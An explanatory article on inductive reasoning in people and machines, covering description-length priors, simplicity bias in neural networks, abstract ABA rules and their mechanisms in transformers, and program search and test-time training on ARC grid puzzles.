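| 2, 8, 64 and nothing else | 19.9 | 4.8 | 24.7 |

"Powers of two" is the preferred rule. "Even" is shorter but leaves too much unexplained, and a list of the examples explains them best but takes too long to write.

To turn this into Bayes' rule, give each hypothesis a prior of 2 to the power of minus its length:

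P(h) = 2^(−L(h))

A rule of 5 bits then has a prior of 1/32 and a rule of 8.3 bits has about 1/320, which is the ten-to-one preference for "even" used earlier. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the likelihood, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ [P(h) × P(X | h)] = L(h) + log₂ [1 / P(X | h)]

The first term is the length of the rule, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the examples. So the rule with the highest posterior also has the shortest total description. Each bit saved doubles the odds. "Powers of two" is about 5.86 bits shorter than "even" overall, so the odds in its favor are 2^5.86, or about 58 to 1, as before. The conversion requires that no rule's code be the beginning of another rule's code, since otherwise the priors could add up to more than 1.

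Ray Solomonoff had made a more ambitious proposal in the 1960s, in which the hypotheses are all the programs that can be written in a general programming language. His method averages the predictions of all the programs that reproduce the observations, rather than choosing the shortest one. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length, so shorter programs count more. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever produce an answer. Practical methods use a smaller language or estimate length with a compression program.

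### What depends on the language

Simplicity depends on the language used to measure it, as the "grue" example showed. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. Take two programming languages, A and B, that can each express any computation. Someone can write an interpreter for B in A, which is a program that runs any program written in B. If the interpreter takes k bits, then anything with an L-bit description in B has a description of at most L + k bits in A. The number k depends on the two languages but not on the rule or the observations.

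For very long observations, the choice of language matters little, because a fixed difference of a thousand bits is small next to a million bits of data. But three numbers between 1 and 100 contain less than 20 bits of information in total, and an interpreter can easily take hundreds. With so few observations, the theorem allows two languages to rank the rules in opposite orders, so it can't be used to show that 8 is a simpler continuation of 2, 4, 6 than 31 is.

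The theorem also doesn't cover languages that can't express every computation, and most models of human learning use such a language. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) studied Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of blocks. It collected new human data on the rule "the majority of blocks is red" and found that people could represent it. The rule can't be written in a formal language that earlier researchers designed specifically for Zendo. A learner confined to that language in effect gives the rule a prior of zero, so the rule's probability stays at zero however many observations the learner makes.

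In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) represents rules in ordinary English rather than a specially designed language. A language model proposes the rules, and the program then weighs them using a likelihood and a prior estimated from people's answers. The ranking still depends on a language, but it is one that people already use for their own ideas.

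### Do people prefer shorter rules?

Psychologists have tried to rank concepts by the complexity of their rules since the 1950s, according to *A Rational Analysis of Rule-Based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008). The best-known result is from Jacob Feldman, who in 2000 studied rules built from "and", "or" and "not". He measured a rule's complexity by counting the features in the shortest formula equivalent to it. "Blue and circle" scores 2. "Blue or circle, but not both" scores 4, because its shortest formula is "(blue and not circle) or (circle and not blue)". Across 41 types of rule, Feldman found that difficulty rose in direct proportion to this score. Here too, the score depends on the language used to write the rule. If the language had a single symbol for "one or the other but not both", the second rule would also score 2.

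People could find long rules harder to learn, as Feldman found, without having the shortest version of each rule in mind. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) doubt that people have these shortest versions in mind. They reused an experiment by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues in which people learned the meaning of an invented adjective, such as "wudsy". In each round, participants saw one to five shapes, marked the ones they thought were wudsy, and then learned the right answers. The 112 rules ranged from "blue" to "the same shape as a yellow object". Loo and colleagues gave language models descriptions of the shapes in words.

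On the last quarter of the shapes, people were right 83.5% of the time, Google's Gemma-7B 84.0% and GPT-4 81.3%. Loo and colleagues then adjusted about 2% of Gemma's weights to match people's answers and tested it on lists of shapes left out of the training. The adjusted model explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers. Rule by rule, it matched them significantly better than a Bayesian model that builds rules from logical symbols, even though the Bayesian model's settings had also been fitted to human data. The Bayesian model learned more of the rules but often learned them differently from people, while Gemma tended to make the same mistakes as people on the same shapes.

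Learning the rules was not enough to match people's answers. When the researchers trained Gemma on the correct answers instead, its accuracy rose to 92.7%, but it explained only 57.6% of the variance in people's answers. The version that matched people better had not merely memorised how people respond to each rule, because it did just as well on 20 rules left out of its training. However, those rules shared parts with the ones it was trained on. The training made almost no difference on rules about which colour was in the majority or the minority, which used a new kind of part.

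Gemma therefore predicts people better in this experiment, but it explains less about them. Two percent of its weights is more than a hundred million adjustable numbers, far more than the Bayesian model has, and nobody knows what rules those numbers encode. Jake Russin, a Brown University researcher who was not involved in the study, told The Brown Daily Herald that training on human language implicitly rewards models for mimicking human thought (*LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, 2026). A good match could therefore come from imitation, even if people and models learn rules differently.

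The doubt about short rules comes from what GPT-4 wrote when Loo and colleagues asked it to state its rules. It tended to add one feature after another. For "blue or green" it wrote, in effect, "green, or a blue triangle or rectangle", which fitted 95% of the shapes it had seen. Among rules that need just "and", "or" and "not", its final rule was equivalent to the true one only 44.1% of the time, against 82.4% for the Bayesian model. Yet its answers were about as accurate as people's. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may patch their rules together this way. This is possible, but the evidence is indirect, because the long rules came from GPT-4 while the close match to people came from Gemma, and Piantadosi's participants described their rules too vaguely to compare.

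### Neural networks and simple functions

A neural network's structure makes some functions much more likely than others, even though the network contains no written prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this preference directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. They used functions that assign 0 or 1 to every combination of seven binary inputs. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸.

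The researchers set an untrained network's weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K estimates the compressed length of the list of its 128 outputs, using a standard compression method. This has the same form as the description-length prior, although nobody had built that prior into the network.

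They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether the preference for simplicity was responsible by spreading the random starting weights more widely, which weakened that preference. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the network now learned functions more complex than the target and made many more errors on simple targets. This happened because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a prior of 2^(−K) cancels the growth and gives every level of complexity a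 similar total probability. With a slightly weaker prior, say 2^(−0.8K), the total grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions with a complexity of 120 are together about a million times as likely as those with a complexity of 20.

Networks that classified small images showed the same pattern, but Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate how the data and the prior combine in these networks, so they argue from the similarity to the small case. They also couldn't make the preference much stronger to test whether that would help. Their theory covers functions with discrete outputs and is about why networks generalise at all, not why one generalises better than another. They expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from other preferences, which arise during training.

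A preference for simplicity helps only if the true function is simple. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, warns that it will probably do harm on more random data. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* raises another objection. It argues that a problem which has resisted solution for decades is unlikely to have a trivial answer, and that a very simple rule that seems to solve one may be relying on a superficial feature of the training examples.

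### Training language models to weigh hypotheses

A language model's expectations come from its training and can be hard to change. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, trained language models further on the same new material they gave to people. The models were more influenced by their prior expectations than people were, and largely failed to generalise what they had learned. The variety of the training examples also matters. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on a rule-learning task. People and networks responded in very similar ways to changes in how diverse and how repetitive the examples were.

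Several groups have therefore tried to teach models to update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, describe training models to copy the predictions of an optimal Bayesian model, for tasks such as working out a user's preferences from a series of choices. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extend the idea to thousands of different situations. Their procedure has four steps:

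1. A language model invents a situation, such as a tournament with a few known results, and asks questions about it, such as how strong one player is.
2. A language model translates the situation into a *probabilistic program*, which states how likely each hidden quantity is beforehand and how it produces the results.
3. A computer runs the program to calculate the posterior for each question.
4. The researchers train a smaller model to give that whole distribution, spread over the numbers from 0 to 100, as its answer.

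Zhang and colleagues produced nearly 15,000 situations this way, with about 60,000 questions. They also tried a simpler method that skips the third step and draws random outcomes from the program. This gives noisier answers but hundreds of times as many.

Before training, Meta's Llama-3-8B spread its probability unevenly and tended to favour multiples of ten. Afterwards, its answers were much closer to the calculated posteriors, including for patterns of results left out of the training, and agreed better with people's judgements. Training on the whole distribution worked better than training on its average alone. Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, without this training, did worse on these questions than Llama had before training.

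Here the correct answer is the one the program calculates, using a prior that came from a language model. The researchers compared their programs with a public set that others had written for the same situations, and the two agreed closely. But a different prior would make different answers correct. If a program assumes that players differ little in strength, a model trained on it will learn to treat one surprising win as luck, even in a sport where such wins are good evidence of skill.

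## Variables: applying a rule to items never seen before

After the examples "ga ti ga" and "li na li", the rule ABA completes "wo fe __" with "wo", because the third item must be the same as the first. The rule specifies only this relation between its variables, or slots, and no particular syllables. Psychologists call such rules abstract, or algebraic.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that people use such rules and that many neural networks can't. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, contrasts an abstract rule with a lookup table. A table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel has no entry for 5, but English speakers can add "-ing" to any verb, even a newly invented one such as "outgorbachev". Marcus concentrates on rules that give every new input its own new output, the simplest of which is copying. A learner who correctly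 copies an unfamiliar item can't have memorised the answer, whereas one who calls an unfamiliar number "even" had only two answers to choose from.

### Infants and syllable patterns

In 1999, Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could learn a pattern such as ABA in two minutes. In their first experiment, 16 infants listened to synthesised three-syllable strings. Half of them heard 16 different ABA strings, such as "ga ti ga", three times each. The other half heard ABB strings, such as "ga ti ti". Each infant then had 12 test trials, in which a light flashed to one side while a speaker behind it repeated a string of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe". The trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after 15 seconds. Infants often look longer at unfamiliar things, so the researchers expected longer looks for the pattern the infant had not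 heard.

Two further experiments, each with 16 infants, ruled out simpler explanations. In the first experiment, some test strings repeated a sequence of sound features from the training strings, such as a voiced consonant (like g) followed by an unvoiced one (like t), so the second experiment removed this overlap. An infant could also tell ABB from ABA just by noticing that a syllable occurs twice in a row, so the third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain a repeated syllable of this kind.

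| Experiment | Mean looking time, familiar pattern | Mean looking time, new pattern | Infants who looked longer at the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, sound features controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

Later experiments found weaker and less consistent effects. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2019) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants. The average difference in infants' responses to new and familiar patterns was small, at 0.25 standard deviations. It was larger for items that were meaningful to infants, such as speech, faces and pictures of dogs, than for tones or abstract shapes. Rabagliati and colleagues concluded from the distribution of statistically significant results that selective publication could not explain the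 whole effect.

Two large replications, both with methods fixed in advance, then found no effect. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds on average when the pattern was familiar and 6.60 seconds when it was new. The data were about three times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. Technical errors affected two of the laboratories, but none of the four found a difference close to the original one.

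In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser and colleagues (2025) tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. They found strong evidence of no effect overall, and no sign of rule learning in 30 of the 31 samples. Age, growing up with several languages, and the testing procedure made no significant difference. *Brief Report*, a follow-up, tested 86 of these infants twice, six months apart, and again found no evidence of rule learning.

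The replications deserve more weight than the pooled average, because the pooled experiments were mostly small and came from only 11 laboratories. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that English-sounding syllables may have been too strange for Dutch infants to get used to in two minutes. That can't explain the result of *ManyBabies 3*, which used new syllables designed for infants from many language backgrounds. Looking time is an indirect measure, so infants may still learn such rules without showing it this way, but the 1999 experiments are no longer good evidence that they do.

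### A network that cannot copy a 1

Marcus's case against neural networks doesn't depend on infants, since adults complete "wo fe __" without effort. His best-known example is a copying task with four training items:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People answer 1111. Some networks answer 1110, and the arithmetic of training explains why. Take a network with one input node and one output node for each digit, in which every output is a weighted sum of the four inputs. The last output is

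y₄ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. The input for w₄ is the last digit, x₄. All four training inputs are even numbers in binary, so x₄ is always 0 and w₄ keeps its small random starting value, say 0.02.

The other three weights settle where the last output is 0 for every training item. The input 0100 requires w₂ = 0, and 1010 requires w₁ + w₃ = 0. For 1111 the last output is therefore

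y₄ = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 0 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.02

The first three outputs have learned to give values close to 1 here, so the answer rounds to 1110. Copying the last digit would require w₄ = 1, but no training item moves it there. Learning to copy the first three digits doesn't change w₄ either, because each output has its own weights.

As Marcus points out, the answer 1110 fits the examples as well as 1111 does, so it is not a miscalculation. All four training items follow the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0", and this network in effect has a prior that favours that rule.

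Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, turns such cases into a general argument. Connectionists model the mind with neural networks, and "eliminative" ones hope to do without symbols and variables altogether. The argument has three premises:

1. People extend universal rules to arbitrary new items.
2. To do the same, these networks would have to generalise outside their training space, for example to a digit or word whose node was never active in training.
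3. The popular kinds of network can't learn to do that.

Marcus concludes that these models can't explain the human ability, though a network whose structure implements symbols might.

### Changing the encoding or sharing the weights

Whether a new item falls outside the training space depends on how the network encodes it. In decimal notation, the four training inputs above are 10, 4, 14 and 0. Suppose a single input node takes the whole number, and the output is y = wx. Training moves w to 1, so the input 15 (1111 in binary) gives 15. Marcus himself points out that a network with one node per variable generalizes this way because it has to treat all values alike. It can therefore learn to copy or double, but not to match arbitrary pairs, such as people's places in a phone book and their telephone numbers. He argues that such a network implements an algebraic rule, so it doesn't support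 those who want to eliminate rules.

Syllables and letters have no such natural scale. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) considers a learner that has to accept two-letter words with identical letters, such as AA, and reject others, such as AB. Its training words never contain Y or Z. If every letter has its own input node, a symmetry prevents many learners from telling YY from YZ. Swapping the nodes for Y and Z in the second position only leaves the training words unchanged, so a learner that treats unused nodes alike must on average give the same ratings after the swap. But the swap turns YY into YZ, so the learner must on average rate those two words the same. Using letters that share features or a different training procedure can break the symmetry.

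In a related reply to the infant experiments, connectionists argued in 1999 that new and old items need to overlap only in the network's internal representations, which it can learn. If an infant's hearing already registers whether each syllable repeats the one before, AAB becomes "same, different" and ABB becomes "different, same", whatever the syllables are. Ordinary statistical learning can then tell the patterns apart. Marcus and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They thought that noticing a repeat already required an algebraic rule, because a system must store one syllable and compare the next with it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a built-in or learned comparison counts as a variable.

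Sharing weights is another solution. If the copying network uses one weight for all four digits, so that yᵢ = wxᵢ for each digit i, training on the first three digits sets w to 1. The network applies the same weight to the fourth digit, so it now outputs 1111. Marcus describes how a computer copies a number in much the same way, by applying the same operation to every bit in parallel. But the network didn't learn from the training data that all the digits should follow one rule, because the designer built that in.

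### How a transformer completes ABA

Transformers compare items directly. They represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A component called an *attention head* computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. At each position, the head multiplies the query by the keys of that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the result. The head turns these results into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. In effect, it copies information from the matching positions to the current one.

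The simplest mechanism for repeating a pattern this way is the *induction head*, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022. In the sequence k q d z k q, an attention head in an early layer marks each position with the token before it, so d is marked "after q". Because the sequence ends in q, an induction head in a later layer finds the position marked "after q" and copies its token, d. This works for any letters, so the mechanism already has variables. But it can't complete "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe __", because "fe" has no earlier occurrence to copy from.

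Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism that fills this kind of blank in Meta's Llama3-70B. They gave it two ABA or ABB examples made of random tokens, followed by an unfinished third. It completed 95% of them correctly. With syllables in place of the tokens, the three stages they found work as follows:

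1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the last "li" in "li na li" with the syllables before it and find the match in first place. They pass on the position of the match and very little about the syllable, which marks the last item as an A. In "li na na" they would mark it as a B.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They collect the marks on the third items of the earlier examples and predict that the next item will also be an A.
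3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the item in the unfinished triple that fills slot A, and copy it: "wo".

The researchers tested this account by moving internal signals between prompts. "Ga ti ga" and "ti ga ga" end in the same syllable, but that final "ga" fills slot A in the first and slot B in the second. If a head's output at that point represented only the syllable, moving it from one prompt to the other would change nothing, but for a small number of heads the move shifted the model's answer towards the one the other pattern requires. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the two syllables of the unfinished triple.

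They also switched off the heads that had shown the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all of the other heads in the same layers to do the same damage. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the two measures.

These tests give good evidence that Llama3-70B represents slots and uses them. The heads in the first two stages kept some trace of the particular tokens, so the representations are not perfectly abstract. The transplants also used only two very simple patterns and 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

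### Training data or architecture

Llama3-70B is a large transformer trained on a huge amount of text, so its success doesn't show which of these factors produced the mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to complete ABA and ABB strings after one example. To check for a general representation of the slots, they calculated the average difference in a network's internal activity between the two patterns. They then added this difference to the network's activity while it processed a new prompt. The *flip rate* is how often this changed the network's answer to the one the other pattern requires.

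The variety of the training data made a large difference:

| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Different training prompts | 200: flip rate near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Different patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

In another test, Li and Webb let some tokens appear only in slot A during training and others only in slot B, then swapped the slots for testing. Networks trained on 100 tokens, all restricted in this way, failed because they had relied on which slot each token usually filled. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed.

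The architecture mattered much less. When Li and Webb removed several features of transformers in turn, the flip rate stayed at about 90% or above. A plain feed-forward network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

This is strong evidence against Marcus's third premise if the premise means that ordinary networks can't learn to use variables without special machinery. The evidence is still consistent with a narrower version, that these networks can't apply a rule to tokens they never saw in training. The networks that succeeded had seen practically every token in training, though in other combinations. Those trained on 200 prompts had seen at most 800 of their 10,000 tokens, and they failed on new prompts, though perhaps also because 200 prompts are too few.

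The plain network also kept one set of shared weights, a table that turned tokens into vectors at every input position and turned the final vector back into a token. Each token therefore had the same description as an input and as an output, unlike the digits in Marcus's copying network. His argument holds for networks that give each item separate, untrained connections, but most language models don't work that way.

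### One error that changes every answer

Variables can also stand for a hidden state of the world. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and language models a game with four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq". The player answers "left" or "right" to each word and learns whether it was correct. From time to time, all the correct answers reverse without warning. A player who represents the hidden state as a variable can change all four answers after one error, rather than relearning them one by one as separate facts.

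Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the player did better than chance on the first new word after that error. People met this standard more often than the models did, and proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met it more often than open ones. In the sessions that met it, accuracy jumped to over 90% for people and about 80% for the open models. These jumps are less impressive than they look, because the researchers selected the sessions by accuracy on that same word.

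Zeng and Wang trained a simple classifier to identify the hidden state from an open model's internal activity for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. It was right 85% of the time in sessions where the model inferred the reversal and 75% of the time in the others. So the models' representation of the hidden state depended less on the particular word when they inferred the reversal.

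Two training experiments suggest that this form of representation helps. Training open models on sequences from the game raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76%. Training them only to represent the hidden state consistently across conditions raised it to 43%. However, the second procedure used the correct hidden state, so it also gave the models some information about the task. Zeng and Wang liken the models' representations to those in the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, but they took the brain data from an earlier study and recorded only the behaviour of their own participants.

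People don't always treat variables as slots that any item can fill, which weakens Marcus's first premise. Studdiford and Lupyan asked 142 people questions such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if it starts north of Ali and Ali turns around. Turning around doesn't change the answer, whatever the landmark, but people were right 64% of the time about distant places and 58% about nearby things, such as a painting. Many of the 46 language models they tested showed similar patterns of error. People can picture a scene when answering these questions, so the results may exaggerate how much content matters in a bare pattern such as ABA.

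### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

The rule "replace the last letter with the next one" has a slot for the letter, but it also depends on the order of the alphabet, which solvers normally take for granted. This order became the subject of a dispute about language models. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy problems, including letter strings, without any training on them.

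Lewis and Mitchell objected that GPT-3 might have relied on similar material in its training text. They gave people and GPT models the same kinds of problem with a shuffled alphabet, which they printed above the question. Suppose, for example, that d and m trade places:

a b c m e f g h i j k l d n o p q r s t u v w x y z

In a shuffled alphabet where m follows c and d follows l, if abc changes to abm, then jkl should change to jkd. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet instead will answer jkm. On simple problems, people did about as well with shuffled alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. On more complex problems, both people and models did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

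Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that the shuffled problems also test counting, because a model has to count to find a letter's place in an unfamiliar order. Language models of that time counted badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved such problems about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell had checked for this kind of difficulty by asking the models for the next or previous letter in a shuffled alphabet, and the models could mostly give it.

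The two sides measured different things. The code handled the counting, but GPT-4 still had to work out which relation to apply, so the reply shows that it could find the abstract rule. Lewis and Mitchell's results show that, unlike people, it could not apply the rule reliably without help once the order was unfamiliar. All the models in this exchange are several generations old as of December 2026. Reasoning models have appeared since, and many can run code, so the old scores are a poor guide to current systems.

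### Learning invented function words

A word can itself be a rule with slots. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught 25 people a small invented language whose sentences stood for rows of coloured circles. Four words named colours: "dax" was red, "wif" green, "lug" blue and "zup" yellow. Three others worked as functions:

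- "dax fep" meant red, red, red;
- "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green;
- "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red.

People saw 14 instructions with their circles, without any explanation of the words, and had to work out the answers to ten new instructions. "Zup" had appeared only by itself, so "zup fep" required them to apply a rule they had inferred from other words to a new item. About 81% of their answers were exactly right. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as translating each word into one circle or keeping the circles in the order of the words when "kiki" should have reversed them.

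Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer on a long series of small languages in which the same words changed meaning from one language to the next. Storing "dax means red" in its weights would have been useless, because "dax" might mean green in another, so the network had to work out the meanings from the examples in its input each time. It then answered new instructions about as accurately as people did and made similar mistakes.

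The similar mistakes are weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the researchers deliberately included human-like errors in the training answers. The accuracy shows that a standard network can learn to apply new functions to new words if that is the only way to succeed in training. The skill was limited to the kinds of problem the network had practised. On other benchmarks, the same method failed when the correct output was longer than any in training.

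## Stating the rule or only predicting the answer

Simon and Kotovsky based their 1963 program for letter series on the idea that people work out a short set of instructions and then follow them. Their language for the instructions had little in it beyond the alphabet, the relations "same letter" and "next letter", and places in memory that each hold one letter. The series m a b m b c m c d m needs only one such place, which starts with the letter a:

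1. Write m.
2. Write the remembered letter.
3. Replace the remembered letter with the next one in the alphabet, and write that.
4. Return to step 1.

Simon and Kotovsky gave the same series to the program and to people. People had more trouble with series whose instructions require remembering two letters than with those that require remembering one. We would expect this if people hold the instructions in mind, but a series with two moving letters may also be harder because more is changing in it.

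Their program uses a *rule-stating method*, which writes out the rule and then runs it. A *direct prediction* method outputs the missing item without writing a rule. Lake and Baroni's network used direct prediction, producing the coloured circles for "zup fep" without writing out what "fep" means. Machine-learning papers call the first method induction and the second transduction, though both are inductive reasoning in the ordinary sense.

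### A grid task solved by searching for a program

The following task is small enough to solve both ways. As before, numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

| | Input, top row / bottom row | Output, top row / bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 0 4 | 4 0 / 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 0 6 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 6 0 |
| Test | 2 0 / 8 0 | ? |

A rule-stating method needs a language of operations. Suppose the language has three operations that move cells (mirror left to right, mirror top to bottom, and turn a quarter clockwise) and 90 that recolour them, each changing every cell of one colour to another of the ten colours. A program is a sequence of operations chosen from these 93, and the search tries shorter programs first.

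None of the 93 one-step programs works. A reflection or a quarter turn puts the 1 in Example 1 in the wrong corner, and recolouring doesn't move it.

There are 93² = 8,649 two-step programs, and five of them reproduce the first two examples. Three of the five rotate the grid by a half turn, using two quarter turns or the two mirrors in either order. The other two combine a mirror with a quarter turn. They swap the top-left and bottom-right corners and leave the other corners in place, so Example 3 eliminates them.

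Of the 804,357 three-step programs, 486 fit all three examples. Each makes a half turn and changes a colour that the examples don't contain, such as "make a half turn, then change every 8 to 2". In 162 of them, the extra step changes a colour in the test grid, which gives a different answer.

Ranking by length selects the half turn, which needs two steps, over the 486 longer programs. Running it on the test input gives 0 8 / 0 2. This is the same preference for short descriptions, measured in steps instead of bits. If the puzzle had included only the first two examples, five programs would have tied for shortest, and between them they give two different answers. A solver allowed two attempts could submit both.

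### Guiding the search

Each extra step multiplies the number of programs by 93, so there are more than five quadrillion eight-step programs. The number grows just as fast in realistic languages. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a language in which a program selects an object in the grid, transforms its shape and draws the result. This language allows 129,600 programs, and adding one or two further operations on the shape raises the number to 88.4 million.

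Many of these programs do the same thing, like the three versions of the half turn. Nguyen and Trinh ran 89,600 candidate programs, from this family and six others, on a fixed set of test grids. No two had the same code, but 39% duplicated the behaviour of another program, allowing for rotations and reflections. Discarding duplicates saves a search a lot of work, but not enough for it to reach long programs.

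The best entries in the first ARC competition, in 2020, mostly searched hand-made languages of this kind, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). The top score rose slowly, from 20% in 2020 to 33% four years later.

Built-in hints about where to look can guide the search. AlexNot, a system without any neural network, gets these hints from small pattern detectors that cover the kind of knowledge ARC assumes, such as movement and counting. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot as looking for the programs that best compress a puzzle. It uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies promising programs and keeps the better results. It takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. Because it keeps many programs, it can weigh several answers instead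 of reporting only one.

A language model can also guide the search. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the examples. A model trained on human code is far more likely to write sensible programs than random ones, so it acts as a prior over programs. Python can express any computation, so the search isn't limited to the programs a hand-made language can express.

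Sampling programs independently wastes the information in near misses. A *refinement loop* uses that information by repeatedly writing a program, running it on the examples, and revising it based on what went wrong. Chollet and colleagues call this the defining theme of ARC research in 2025. Two independent entrants, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, built two of the best-known versions. Pang's system writes Python and collects useful code in a library for later tasks. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman explains his switch from Python to rules written in English. English is more flexible, but a computer can't run it, so a language model has to apply the rule to each grid. The two systems did about equally well. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for Berman's, and 77.1%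 and 26.0% for Pang's.

Refinement can raise a model's score without changing the model. The company Poetiq built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq's system has a model write code for the task, runs and checks the code, fixes errors, and combines several independent runs (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). ARC Prize (2025) found that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

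A system called SOAR also trained its language model on the records of its own searches, so that the model wrote better programs for the next search.

All these methods check a program only against the examples, so more searching also finds more wrong programs that fit, like the 162 three-step programs above.

### The same task by test-time training

A direct prediction method starts with a network that already knows how to read and write grids. Test-time training then adjusts the network to the puzzle. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues popularised a version in 2024 that makes its practice material by leaving out one example at a time. On the task above it works like this:

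1. *Make practice puzzles.* Hide the output of Example 1 and treat it as a test, with Examples 2 and 3 as the examples. Do the same for Example 2 and for Example 3. This gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
2. *Make variations.* Rotate or reflect all the grids in a practice puzzle in the same way, and swap colours consistently. There are eight orientations of a grid, so with 16 colour schemes the three puzzles become 3 × 8 × 16 = 384.
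3. *Adjust the weights.* Run gradient descent briefly, so that the network gives more probability to the correct outputs of the practice puzzles.
4. *Predict.* Give the network the real test input in several orientations and colour schemes, and convert each answer back to the original form.
5. *Vote.* Submit the two answers that get the most support.

The variations add information in this case. A quarter turn changes Example 1 into 0 1 / 0 0 → 0 0 / 1 0, and recolouring 1 as 6 then makes it identical to Example 3. A rotation can change other rules, such as turning "mirror left to right" into "mirror top to bottom". This does no harm as long as every pair in the practice puzzle gets the same rotation, because the puzzle is still consistent.

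Voting works because correct answers from different views match once the method converts them back, while mistakes tend to differ. For example, after a quarter turn, the test input is 8 2 / 0 0 and the right output is 0 0 / 2 8. Turning that output back gives 0 8 / 0 2, the same answer as in the original view.

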